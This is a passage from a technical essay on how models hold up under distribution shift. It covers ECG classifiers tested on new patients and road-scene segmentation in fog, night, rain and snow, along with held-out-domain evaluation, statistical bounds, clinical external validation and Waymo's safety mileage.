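Gupta, Panwar and Roy (2026), in *HeartBeatAI*, ran a more direct test on four databases of 12-lead recordings. Their model assigns whole recordings to seven classes, and they trained it with techniques meant to reduce the effects of shift. They compared training on part of a database with training on all of the other three:

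| Test database | Training recordings, same database | Macro-F1 | Training recordings, other three | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 6,651 | 0.98 | 33,054 | 0.87 |
| CPSC2018 | 4,375 | 0.80 | 36,305 | 0.57 |
| Georgia | 4,673 | 0.53 | 35,879 | 0.39 |
| PTB-XL | 14,090 | 0.75 | 22,427 | 0.42 |

On CPSC2018, training on about 4,400 recordings from the same source gave better results than training on 36,000 from elsewhere. One exception was a plainer network that Gupta and colleagues used for comparison, which scored 0.28 on Georgia after training on Georgia and 0.38 after training on the other three databases. When a model has learned little from its own database, more data from other places can help.

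A stronger version of the objection concerns foundation models, large networks that developers pretrain on a great many recordings, mostly without labels, and then adapt to particular tasks. Li and colleagues tested one from 2025, xECG, on new patients from each of their four databases. Its macro-F1 on MIT-BIH was 0.44, compared with 0.52 for the much simpler SVM. The SVM also scored higher on SVDB and INCART, while xECG scored higher on VitalDB, by 0.70 to 0.60. One model is too little evidence to judge the whole approach, but pretraining did not remove xECG's difficulty with new patients.

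Even if the training data include both wide normal beats and wide ventricular beats, a classifier still has to distinguish them in a new patient. The surrounding beats can help, and using them requires no data collected in advance. When Li and colleagues removed the measurements of rhythm and beat shape from their system, its macro-F1 on MIT-BIH fell from 0.59 to 0.35.

### Labelling the first minutes

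The other objection is that a hospital can wait until the patient arrives and label the start of the recording. For decades, researchers have built classifiers that use such labels. In *A patient adapting heartbeat classifier using ECG morphology and heart-beat interval features* (de Chazal and Reilly, 2006), a general classifier first labels the new recording. An expert then checks some of the beats and corrects any mistakes, and the system adapts to the corrected labels. An older design trains a small classifier on the patient's own beats and combines its outputs with those of a general one.

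Blanchard and colleagues suggested a similar approach for blood cells. They proposed fitting a new classifier to the patient's few labelled cells, with a penalty for moving away from the general classifier. Where the patient's labels provide little information, the new classifier largely keeps the general classifier's predictions. Methods that adapt to a patient without any labels differ in that no expert corrects them.

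Labelling a patient's heartbeats takes time, since ten minutes of recording contain about 760 beats at the MIT-BIH average of 76 a minute. Checking a classifier's answers is quicker than labelling from scratch, but a cardiologist still has to do it for every patient, and perhaps again after someone moves an electrode or changes a drug. That effort may be reasonable for a day-long recording, which would contain about 109,000 beats, but it is much less reasonable for a patient who needs a diagnosis in five minutes.

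A harder problem is that the first minutes may not contain the beats that matter. *Examining cross database global training to evaluate* (2020) explains that frequent ventricular beats can be a warning of ventricular fibrillation and sudden death, so a monitor must not miss them. Yet many patients have no arrhythmia to label for long periods. *Interpretable temporal fusion network of multi- and multi-class arrhythmia classification* (Kim, 2026) counts episodes of abnormal rhythm in only 28 of the 47 people in MIT-BIH, even though the database's makers chose more than half of the recordings for their arrhythmias. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast and dangerous rhythm, accounted for 0.27% of events, and the shortest episode lasted 1.5 seconds.

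Suppose a patient has one such episode a day on average, at random times. The probability that the first ten minutes contain at least one is

1 − e^(−10/1440) ≈ 0.7%.

The hospital would have to wait about three days for a 95% chance of recording an episode, but the classifier is meant to detect that episode when it happens.

Labelled normal beats are still useful. Ten minutes of them from someone with a bundle branch block show that this person's normal beats are wide, which removes one of the main sources of confusion between patients. They also give the classifier a baseline for detecting unusual beats. They don't show what a ventricular beat will look like in this patient, or whether an unusual beat is dangerous or just the result of a loose electrode, so the classifier has to rely on training data from other patients for that.

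## New weather: the case from road-scene segmentation

Weather recurs, unlike an individual patient, so a carmaker can film one winter's storms and train a model on them before the next. The difficulty is covering every condition, and Zhou and colleagues call it infeasible to collect data for all scenes and all weather conditions. How serious this is depends on how much worse a model performs in weather it has never seen, and on how many kinds of weather it must be trained on before it performs well in the rest.

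### What weather does to an image

Fog scatters some of an object's light before it reaches the camera, and adds light of its own. Bi, You and Gevers, in *Generalized Foggy-Scene Semantic Segmentation by Frequency Decoupling*, give the usual formula for the brightness I that the camera records at a pixel:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd).

J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object in metres, and β is the density of the fog. The fraction of the object's light that arrives is t. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 5%, which equals 2.996/β (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017, *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*). By definition, visibility in fog is below one kilometre.

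At a visibility of 150 m, β is about 0.02. For an object 50 m away, t = e^(−1) ≈ 0.37. Suppose a pedestrian at that distance wears a coat with a brightness of 40, on a scale from 0 to 255, and stands right in front of a wall with a brightness of 100. If the fog has a brightness of 200, the coat appears as 141 and the wall as 163. The fog has reduced the difference between them from 60 to 22, or 37% of its original value. If the pedestrian and wall were 150 m away, the difference would be 3, and camera noise could easily hide it.

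Software could reverse the formula if it had β, A and every distance, but it usually has none of these. Dividing by t also multiplies the camera's noise, by 2.7 at 50 m and by 20 at 150 m. Each new fog has its own density, light and distances, as Bi and colleagues point out, so a model trained on one fog may still do badly in another. The formula also assumes that the fog is uniform and that A is the same everywhere, which is generally true only by day.

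Other conditions also hide some parts of a scene and only change how others look. Darkness hides whatever the camera underexposes, turns the sky black and makes windows glow. Raindrops on the lens or windscreen hide patches of the scene. A wet road hides little, but it shines, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, note that models easily confuse a wet sidewalk with the road. Snow on the ground mostly changes colours and textures, though it also buries kerbs and lane markings. Low sun shining into the lens can drive pixels to their maximum value, and no processing can recover the lost detail.

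The difference matters because a model can learn a changed appearance from examples, but more training data can't restore what the camera failed to record. The model may still guess what is missing from the surroundings.

### How ACDC was made

In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) set out to fill a gap in the available data. They had looked through the 10,000 labelled images of BDD100K, a large driving dataset, and found that only 1,346 showed fog, night, rain or snow, and only 23 of those showed fog.

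ACDC contains 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 of night. They were chosen from GoPro footage recorded over several days of driving in Switzerland, mainly in towns but also on motorways and country roads. Each recording has only one of the four conditions, so the foggy images show daytime fog without rain or snow. The dataset includes only stretches where the condition was intense, and every route was driven again in clear daylight.

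Professional annotators first labelled what they could recognise from the image alone. They then used the video and the clear-weather image of the same place to fill gaps and correct mistakes. Each image took 3.3 hours on average, or about 13,200 hours for the whole dataset. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) reports a little over 1.5 hours per image for Cityscapes, whose images show clear weather by day.

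The two steps give a rough measure of how much the weather hid. Annotators could reliably label about 85% of the pixels from the image alone. With the extra material, they labeled another 7.5%, and they left the last 7.5% blank. Some of those pixels might have been unclear on a sunny day too.

### How far clear-weather models fall

HRNet, a 2020 network, scored 80.4% mIoU on Cityscapes when trained on that dataset. The Cityscapes-trained version scored 35.3% on ACDC overall, with 38.4% in fog, 20.6% at night, 44.8% in rain and 35.1% in snow. The other four clear-weather models that Sakaridis and colleagues tested scored between 33.1% and 43.7% overall, and all five did worst at night.

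The table gives HRNet's IoU on five classes, in percent. The first number in each cell is for training on Cityscapes and the second for training on all four ACDC conditions.

| Class | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 57 / 95 | 50 / 96 | 65 / 96 | 60 / 94 |
| Sidewalk | 19 / 81 | 10 / 79 | 7 / 83 | 9 / 77 |
| Person | 28 / 63 | 38 / 72 | 41 / 75 | 39 / 83 |
| Terrain (such as grass) | 16 / 79 | 3 / 40 | 36 / 55 | 0 / 58 |
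| Sky | 82 / 98 | 0 / 83 | 80 / 99 | 33 / 98 |

Some of these failures matter more than others, which the mIoU does not reflect. A car can probably drive safely without recognising the night sky, but mistaking a sidewalk for road, or missing a person, could be fatal.

Training HRNet on ACDC raised its overall score on that dataset from 35.3% to 75.0%, recovering about 40 of the 45 points it had lost. Most of the loss therefore came from appearances the model had not learned, such as a black sky, rather than from missing information. The recovery looks better than it was because the scores leave out pixels that annotators could not label, and because ACDC's test images come from the same camera as its training images. Geography probably contributed little to the original drop, since both datasets come from central Europe.

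Newer networks' scores drop much less. In *MUSES*, Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues (2024) trained a larger model, Mask2Former, on Cityscapes. It scored 83.7% there and 65.7% on ACDC, a drop of 18 points instead of 45. On their own dataset, MUSES, which also contains foggy, rainy and snowy nights, it scored 58.9%. Premise 1, that the target differs in ways that raise the error, still holds for these models. *LiDSeg* (2026) describes the same decline in bad weather as a current problem.

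### Counting the conditions

If new weather raises the error, a developer might try to collect all of it. Reddy, Singhal and colleagues, in *Master of All*, consider it impractical to collect even unlabelled images of every adverse condition "or their exponential number of combinations". They don't count the combinations, but a rough count is easy to make. Suppose a developer distinguishes:

- 5 types of weather: clear, fog, rain, snow and hail
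- 4 light levels: day, dusk, a lit street at night and an unlit road at night
- 5 intensities of the weather
- 4 road surfaces: dry, wet, snowy and icy
- 6 types of scene: city centre, suburb, village, country road, motorway and mountain pass
- 5 states of the lens: clean, wet, muddy, partly iced and dazzled by a light

That makes 5 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 6 × 5 = 12,000 combinations. ACDC's 4,006 images could cover at most a third of them, and they actually cover far fewer because no recording combines two of ACDC's four conditions.

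The count includes some combinations that should be removed, since clear weather has no intensity and others, such as heavy snow on a dry road, hardly occur. It also leaves out the season, the country, roadworks and much else, which would increase the total.

A hundred images of each combination would make 1.2 million images. The labelling time depends on whose figures one uses:

| Dataset | Hours per image | Hours for 1.2 million images |
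|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 1.5 | 1.8 million |
| ACDC | 3.3 | 4.0 million |
| MUSES | 4.7 | 5.7 million |

MUSES took longest to annotate because its annotators also consulted data from other sensors, including lidar, which measures distances with a laser. Its hardest images took nearly nine hours each.

At ACDC's rate, the job would take about 2,200 people one year, if each worked 1,800 hours. At $15 an hour, it would cost about $59 million, which a large carmaker could afford. But adding three more factors with five levels each would multiply the number of combinations by 125 and raise the cost to about $7.4 billion. Whether the labelling is affordable depends on how finely the developer divides the conditions, and the combinatorial argument is no basis for choosing one division over another.

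Labelling can also be much faster. Annotators spent less than seven minutes on each of the 20,000 coarsely labelled Cityscapes images. *KITTI-360* (2021) reports a rate of 0.75 minutes per image. Its annotators spent about three hours labelling a stretch of street in 3D, and those labels could be used for about 240 frames. At that rate, 1.2 million images would take only 15,000 hours.

That saving applies to many frames of one street, which mostly show the same weather, so it does little to cover more conditions. Labelling in 3D also needs good distance measurements. In the foggy images of MUSES, the lidar got no returns from 22% of the labelled people and vehicles, and fewer than ten from 43%. Brödermann and colleagues chose to label in 2D partly because lidar works less well in bad weather.

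### What a carmaker can collect

The supply of bad-weather images has grown whenever someone has gone out to record them. In 2017 Sakaridis and colleagues had 101 labelled images of real fog, and they added artificial fog to Cityscapes because real foggy images were hard to collect and annotate. Four years later ACDC had 1,000 such images. MUSES has 583, including 250 taken at night.

Reddy and colleagues give a rainy night as an example of an impractical combination. MUSES contains 250 images of rainy nights, which the team recorded in Switzerland with the rest of the dataset between November 2022 and July 2023. A team can record any single condition of this kind if it chooses to.

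A small number of labelled images from the new conditions can improve a model considerably. DeepLabv2, an older network, scored 38.0% on ACDC when trained on Cityscapes, 47.1% when trained on 100 labelled ACDC images, and 55.3% when trained on all 1,600. The first 100 images, which took about 330 hours to label, thus brought more than half of the gain. Adding bad-weather images to the training data need not make a model worse in good weather. HRNet trained on both datasets together scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC.

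Carmakers can also record far more driving than a research group can. Suppose a condition accounts for one in every 100,000 hours of driving. One test car driven eight hours a day would need about 34 years to record an hour of it. A fleet of 100,000 customers' cars with cameras, each driven an hour a day, would encounter about an hour of it every day. This can happen before the company releases an automated system, while people are still driving. The cars also pass the same places in clear weather, so the fleet can supply the kind of matching images that ACDC's annotators used.

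The recordings still have gaps. Sending back all the video would be expensive, so software in the car has to choose which clips to keep, and it may discard footage of unusual conditions. Drivers stay at home in the worst ice storms, so the fleet records little of them. A fleet in one country also records little about roads in another country where the company plans to sell cars.

Most fleet video would have no labels, but unlabelled images can still improve a model. Li and colleagues used ACDC's training images without their labels and reached 75.7% on its test set, close to the 76.3% that Mask2Former achieved with labels. But they needed labelled test images to measure that score.

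### Does every combination need data?

The figure of 12,000 would matter less if a model trained on each condition separately could handle them in combination. A person who has driven in fog and driven at night doesn't need to learn to drive on foggy nights from scratch.

In a related experiment, Sakaridis and colleagues trained a network, DeepLabv3+, on 400 images from one ACDC condition at a time and tested each version on all four conditions. Each column of the table gives one version's mIoU in percent, starting with a version trained on Cityscapes for comparison.

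| Tested in | Trained in clear weather | Trained in fog | Trained at night | Trained in rain | Trained in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.7 | 68.7 | 58.5 | 65.2 | 59.2 |
| Night | 25.0 | 40.7 | 59.2 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Rain | 50.0 | 63.5 | 55.6 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 63.5 | 70.5 |

Training on any one bad condition improved the score on every other. The model trained in rain scored 65.2% in fog, achieving 85% of the gain from training on fog. Transfer to night was weakest. The best model trained on another condition, again the rain model, achieved 61% of the gain from training on night images.

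The shared camera probably explains part of these gains, since the Cityscapes version had not been trained on its images. Even so, a developer can clearly improve a model's performance in a condition without having images of it. Training on several conditions together can also improve performance in one of them. HRNet scored 70.2% in snow after training on snow alone and 76.3% after training on all four conditions.

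The best evidence on combinations of conditions comes from training a model on one dataset and testing it on another. ACDC includes fog, rain, snow and night, but never two of them at once, while 30% of the images in MUSES show fog, rain or snow at night. Brödermann and colleagues found that Mask2Former scored 66.9% on MUSES after training on ACDC, compared with 58.9% after training on Cityscapes and 77.1% after training on MUSES itself. Training on the conditions separately thus closed a little under half of the gap between the Cityscapes and MUSES results.

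The combinations alone may not explain the rest of the gap, because MUSES also has a different camera and its labels cover more of the barely visible regions, which are harder to get right. A cleaner test would train a model on foggy days and clear nights from MUSES, then test it on foggy nights from the same dataset. MUSES has images for all three groups, though each group is small.

For physical reasons, some combinations should be worse than their separate effects added together. Headlights light up fog at night, which makes A uneven. On a rainy night, the wet road reflects lamps, an effect that is weak on a dry night or a rainy day. A model can't learn either effect from the separate conditions. Other combinations, such as rain in a suburb and rain in a village, probably add little new.

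A developer who has checked off "snow" on a list of 12,000 combinations may still encounter snow that differs from the images collected. *Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a competition on images with blur, darkness, snow, haze and glare. SegFormer-B5, a standard network, scored 16.1 points lower on the competition's test set than on its validation set. The competition entry, a smaller network with more varied training, scored 59.9% on the test set, 6.5 points lower than on the validation set. Part of such a gap can come from tuning a model to the validation images.

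### Which conditions stay out of reach

Images of some conditions, such as thick fog on a busy street, remain hard to collect. Brödermann and colleagues found heavy fog mostly in the countryside, where there are fewer people and cars. Their foggy images contain an average of 2.1 labelled people and vehicles, compared with 9.6 in clear weather and 12.1 in rain, partly because annotators could not make out individuals in the fog. A dataset with hundreds of foggy images may therefore have very few of crowded crossings. Fog was also the condition in which HRNet did worst on people after training on ACDC.

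Other conditions end before a crew can reach them. After a shower, low sun on a wet road may dazzle a camera for ten minutes before the light changes or the road dries. A fleet will sometimes record such a moment by chance, but it can't arrange one at a particular junction or repeat it with a different car in the way.

Data collection can also exclude bad conditions by accident. MUSES coated the glass in front of its cameras with a water repellent and wiped it regularly. This was a sensible way to get usable images, but a customer may drive for a week with mud on the lens.

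Labels are harder to obtain than images in all these cases. A second drive in clear weather shows where the road and buildings were, but not a pedestrian who has since walked away. Even with the video and a matching clear image, ACDC's annotators had to leave 7.5% of the pixels unlabeled, and paying them more would not have made those pixels readable. The parts of a scene that bad weather hides most completely may therefore have no correct label to score a model against.

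"Infeasible" is therefore too strong a word for collecting images of daytime fog, snow or rainy nights, and buyers can reasonably expect a carmaker to have tested its system in these conditions if it sells the system for use in them. What is infeasible is collecting labelled images of every rare, brief or local condition and every combination of them. A carmaker can collect some of these images, but it will release its system without the rest, and its engineers will have to assume that the model performs about as well in the unrecorded conditions as in the recorded ones.

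## What tests on held-out patients and conditions can show

A developer who can't test a model on its target domain can hold out one of the domains already collected as a stand-in, train on the others and measure the error on the held-out one. Zhou and colleagues report that researchers often evaluate domain generalization this way and call it leave-one-domain-out. Holding out each domain in turn gives one score per domain. The inter-patient split of MIT-BIH is a version that takes less computation, because it holds out 22 people at once and needs only one trained model.

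### What the hidden domain stands in for

Suppose a developer has recordings from 44 patients and trains 44 models, each time leaving out a different patient and testing the model on that patient. Assume a new patient is exchangeable with these 44, meaning that any of the 45 was equally likely to arrive last. The average error across the 44 tests is then an unbiased estimate of the expected error on a new patient for a model trained on 43 patients.

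The developer will usually release another model, trained on all 44 patients. Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization* that the models in a leave-one-out test serve only to compare training methods. The released model is probably slightly better than those models because it has learned from one more patient.

If the test patients and future patients are not exchangeable, the average score describes only the test patients. MIT-BIH is not a random sample of patients, so a model's score on it could underestimate or overestimate its performance on a hospital's next hundred patients.

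### Many beats, few patients

The precision of such a test depends mainly on the number of domains. With K patients and n beats from each,

variance of the average error = B/K + W/(K × n),

where B is the variance of the error rate between patients and W is the average variance between beats from one patient. This assumes that a patient's beats are independent once the patient's error rate is fixed. Recording more beats from the same patients reduces only the second term.

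The test half of MIT-BIH has 22 patients and about 50,000 beats. Suppose a classifier's error rate averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 8 points between patients, which is about what Muandet and colleagues found for blood cells. Variation between patients alone gives a standard error of 8/√22 ≈ 1.7 points, while sampling a limited number of beats gives 0.13. Ten times as many beats from each patient would barely change the total standard error, but four times as many patients would halve it. Treating the 50,000 beats as independent examples would give a margin of error less than a tenth of the correct size.

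Kim (2026), in *Transport What Shares the Conduction Pathway*, calculated such margins by resampling whole patients. The table shows results for a heartbeat classifier trained on MIT-BIH, before any adjustment to the new patient. The score is the average of F1 on supraventricular (S) and ventricular (V) beats, in percent. Icentia11k is a collection of recordings from chest patches.

| Test set | Patients | Score | 95% interval |
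|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH, test half | 22 | 44.1 | 30.4 to 56.5 |
| Icentia11k, subset | 73 | 41.1 | 20.0 to 53.8 |
| Icentia11k, full test | 493 | 34.5 | 27.4 to 41.8 |

The full Icentia11k test included 3.6 million beats, but the interval is still 14 points wide. The interval for 73 patients is wider than the one for 22, probably because a few of the 73 supply most of the abnormal beats.

In theorems about training, the number of domains and the number of samples in each are also separate requirements. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) proves a guarantee for new domains that requires a minimum for each number. The guarantee in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) requires both numbers to grow.

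### When no patient fails

A hospital may care less about the average than about how many patients the classifier fails badly. Suppose it counts a failure whenever the classifier misses more than half of a patient's ventricular beats, and none of 22 test patients is a failure. If the true failure rate among patients is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^22. The largest p that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

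p = 1 − 0.05^(1/22) ≈ 12.7%.

A perfect result on 22 patients is thus compatible with a failure rate as high as one patient in eight. In MIT-BIH the bound is 13.3%, because one of the 22 also has a recording in the training half. A single failure among the 22 would raise the bound to about 20%. With no failures among 493 patients, it would be 0.6%. A hospital that wanted a bound of 1% would need 299 patients without a failure. These figures assume that the test patients are a random sample of future ones and that the hospital defined failure before it saw the results.

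Putting ACDC's four conditions into the formula gives 52.7%, but this number is meaningless because the conditions (fog, night, rain and snow) were chosen by hand rather than sampled at random. A thousand images of fog can show precisely how a model performs in that kind of fog, but they put no limit on how often it will fail in other conditions.

A carmaker could get a real bound by randomly sampling the drives its customers' cars record and counting each drive as one test. The sample would cover ordinary driving well but include very little of the rare weather that causes the most concern.

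### Average and worst case

Zhou and colleagues note that most studies report the average score over the hidden domains, while some report the worst. The two can rank models in nearly opposite order. The ACDC experiment described earlier trained one network on each condition separately. These are the scores of the four versions over all four conditions, in percent mIoU:

| Trained in | Average | Worst |
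|---|---|---|
| Fog | 58.0 | 40.7 (at night) |
| Night | 55.7 | 49.6 (in snow) |
| Rain | 62.1 | 46.0 (at night) |
| Snow | 59.3 | 38.0 (at night) |

The night version has the lowest average score but the best worst-case score. This isn't purely a test on held-out conditions, because each version was trained on one of the four, but the trade-off is real. The rain version is better for a car that will meet all four conditions equally often, while the night version is better if a very bad score in any one of them is unacceptable.

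A model's worst score across the tested domains may be much better than its score in a domain that was not tested. Hwang and colleagues give an example in which a model has to sort coloured digits into two groups. In three domains, colour agrees with the correct group for 90%, 85% and 80% of the images, while the digit's shape gives the right answer for 75% in all three. A model that uses only colour therefore scores higher than one that uses only shape, both on average and in its worst domain. In a fourth domain where colour agreed with the group for only 10% of the images, the colour model would be wrong on 90% of them and the shape model on 25%.

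They propose adding a penalty for uneven results:

worst error + (worst error − best error) / (N − 2),

where N is the number of domains. The colour model gets 20 + 10 = 30 and the shape model 25 + 0 = 25, so the shape model wins. In experiments on a larger version of this dataset, the average error put plain training about level with the best method, although its true worst-case error was much higher. Hwang and colleagues could measure the true worst case because they had generated all the domains themselves. On real data their formula relies on the assumption that a model with uneven scores on known domains will do worse on unknown ones. A model can score evenly in fog, rain and snow and still fail in hail.

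### Choosing settings without the target

Developers usually train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the best. If they choose by the score on the hidden domain, that domain is no longer hidden, and part of the best version's lead will be luck. If 20 versions were equally good and each score had an independent random error of 1.7 points, the best would score about 3 points above its true level. In practice the inflation is smaller, because versions tested on the same patients share much of the same random error. The best version may also have a real advantage on the hidden domain that doesn't carry over to other domains.

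*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares choosing settings by their score on the target domain with two methods that need no target data. One uses the score on examples held out from the training domains, and the other uses the score on a whole training domain that was held out. The paper adds that choosing on the target domain can also make a method look worse than it is, because it allowed each method only 20 tries. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) recounts the earlier paper's finding that specialised methods lost most of their advantage on coloured digits once researchers stopped choosing settings on the target domain.

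*OoD-Bench* (2021) uses a domain that is in neither the training nor the test data. This assumes that a model that does well on that domain will also do well on the test domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends testing on several domains at once, because settings that suit one domain by chance are less likely to suit all of them.

These rules restrain a single team, but a whole field can tune to a test set that it uses for years. The MIT-BIH split dates from 2004, and Mommen and colleagues still test on the same 22 recordings. The recordings' labels are public, and anyone designing a new classifier knows which earlier designs scored well on them. Kim guarded against this by freezing his model before running it once on Icentia11k. He had already set the decision rules on MIT-BIH and changed one component after seeing results on two other databases.

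Researchers have reported scores on ACDC since 2021, but no one seems to have directly measured how far they have tuned their models to it. Some tuning is likely, because researchers copy successful designs. Measuring it would take a new set of images from the same camera and the same kinds of roads. If recent models lost more points on the new images than older models did, tuning would be the likely reason. MUSES can't be used for this because it was recorded with a different camera and in harder conditions.

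### When the hidden domains are too alike

Many methods train a model to ignore the differences between its source domains. Zhou and colleagues doubt that such a model will also ignore differences not found among those domains, especially if the sources are not very diverse. The same doubt applies to tests on a held-out domain, since it comes from the same collection as the others. ACDC's four conditions, for example, share a camera, a country and a labelling procedure. A model that passes a test on held-out snow images has been shown to work only on Swiss snow filmed by that camera, but a carmaker will use different cameras in other countries.

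In Kim's results, F1 fell from 44.1% on unseen patients from MIT-BIH to 34.5% on patients from a different collection, Icentia11k, who wore chest patches. The intervals overlap, so chance may explain some of the drop. Class frequencies explain more of it. Only 0.6% of the Icentia11k beats are S beats, compared with 3.7% in the MIT-BIH test half, and F1 falls when a class is rarer even if the classifier separates the classes equally well.

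### How often clinical products face outside tests

Clinical developers can avoid this problem through external validation, which means testing at hospitals that supplied no training data. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to analyse 1,227 public summaries of AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by July 2025. The share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose over the years from 20% to more than 50%, while the share that mentioned prospective testing, on patients enrolled after the study began, stayed near 10%.

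The share tested at outside hospitals could be lower than 50%, because tests at several sites may include the sites that supplied the training data. It could also be higher, because some summaries may leave out tests that took place. The language model's classification of multi-site testing matched the human readers' in 86% of the summaries that both classified.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* applies a stricter standard and links 34 (2.5%) of the devices cleared by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

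Reviews report very different rates of testing on independent data. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, 40 of 213 studies (19%) tested their model on an independent dataset. Most of the 40 used another public benchmark, which could be a later edition of the one they had trained on. Tests on data from several independent hospitals were rare. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* reports external validation in 69 studies, or 76% of its sample. The two reviews covered different studies and may have defined external validation differently.

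These counts don't show how much accuracy changes at a new hospital. Results from research models suggest that the change can be large. In the four-database ECG experiment by Gupta and colleagues, macro-F1 was 0.11 to 0.33 lower when the training data came from the other three databases. A good result at one outside hospital also doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* describes growing calls to test a model at every clinic before it is used there. A clinic can do this with a few hundred of its own patients, though it has to pay someone to label their data.

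### Miles without a crash

The best-known calculation for driving is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. It uses the same formula as the bound for patients, with miles in place of people. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

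Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It drives millions of miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million soon afterwards. Reaching that total doesn't settle the question of deaths, because there must be no deaths in those 275 million miles. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

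The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury. These figures measure harm to people, and hardly any of the clinical devices have been tested for that. They apply to the whole vehicle, with all its sensors and software, not to a segmentation model alone.

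As with heartbeats, a great many miles can come from very few domains. Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area account for 89% of Waymo's miles, and Austin and Atlanta for the rest. The reduction in injury crashes ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Because Waymo chose these cities, the result in a sixth could fall outside that range. Koopman (2025) adds in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update may invalidate earlier experience. Waymo pools the miles from its many releases because each release alone has too few for firm conclusions, and it assesses each new release separately before use.

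Waymo publishes its miles by city but not by weather, so no one outside the company can tell how many were driven in severe conditions. The Bay Area's 82 million miles must include plenty of fog and rain. Almost none of the total can have been driven in snow, since Waymo says its cities had no appreciable snowfall.

Waymo also stops driving in some of the worst weather. On 18 November 2026 it suspended its Bay Area service in heavy rain and flooding (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). Several cars had been unable to get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later it paused again before a storm arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Pausing is sensible, but it keeps such storms out of the driving record, and driving more miles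 in better weather can't fill that gap.

Showing parity with human drivers on injury crashes in a single condition, such as snow, could take less than a million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. If 0.1% of Waymo's miles, or 271,000, had been in snow without an injury crash, a driver with the human crash rate would have had a 36% chance of doing as well by luck. About 800,000 miles without an injury crash would reduce that chance to 5%. The human rate is probably higher in snow, and if so, fewer miles would be enough to show parity.

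Waymo may soon be able to collect data from driving in snow. Waymo's *From the road* (July 2026) announced that driverless operation would soon begin in Denver, which gets about 56 inches of snow a year. The service there has since opened to passengers, but The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* notes that the company did not say whether the cars would drive in snow.

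## Training without data from the target

In domain generalization, researchers try to reduce the errors found in held-out tests without using any data from the target. The four main strategies are removing the differences between source domains, simulating the shift during training, randomly varying the training data, and starting from a model pretrained on a very large collection of other data.

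### Making the sources look alike

A network's inner layers turn its input into numbers called features, which the network then classifies. Alignment methods are based on the assumption that features distributed alike in every source will probably be distributed alike in the target. At each training step, the method takes a batch from every source, measures how far the feature distributions differ, and adds that difference to the classification error as a penalty. DICA, which Muandet and colleagues tested on blood cells, transforms the measurements to make their distributions more alike across sources.

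Road models often have only one source, so there are no other sources to align it with. Instance normalization can be used instead because it works on one image at a time. For each feature, it subtracts the mean over the image and divides by the standard deviation. The fog formula from earlier, I = J × t + A × (1 − t), shows why this can help. If every object were equally far away, t would be the same for all pixels. Subtracting the mean would then remove the term A × (1 − t), and dividing by the standard deviation would remove t, so the foggy and clear images would be identical after normalization.

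On a real street the cancellation is only partial. At a visibility of 150 m, t is about 0.82 for a car 10 m away and 0.14 for one 100 m away, and no single mean and standard deviation can correct both. Normalization can also discard useful information. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025), a survey of more than 40 methods, reports that normalization helps in a network's early layers, where it removes style, but does harm in the deeper ones. A later method, instance selective whitening, alters an image's colours, finds which relations between features this changes, and suppresses only those.

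Qian, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *WeatherDG*, retrained several such methods on Cityscapes and tested them on ACDC's validation images. A plain ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, scored 35.9% mIoU. It scored 42.0% with instance normalization in some layers and 41.7% with selective whitening.

Perfectly aligning features across databases can force errors when class frequencies differ between them. Among normal and supraventricular (S) beats, S beats make up 2.7% of the MIT-BIH test set that Ayyub and colleagues used and 7.0% of their SVDB test set. If the features had exactly the same distribution in both databases, any classifier using them would label the same share of beats as S in both. Its error rates on the two databases would therefore add up to at least 4.3%, which is a lot when only 2.7% of the beats in one database are S. Aligning each class separately avoids this problem,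 and the source labels make that possible.

### Rehearsing the shift

Meta-learning methods hold out some sources during training itself. For heartbeats, one step would work like this:

1. Divide the source patients at random into practice patients and stand-ins for new patients.
2. Calculate how a small training step on the practice patients would change the model's weights.
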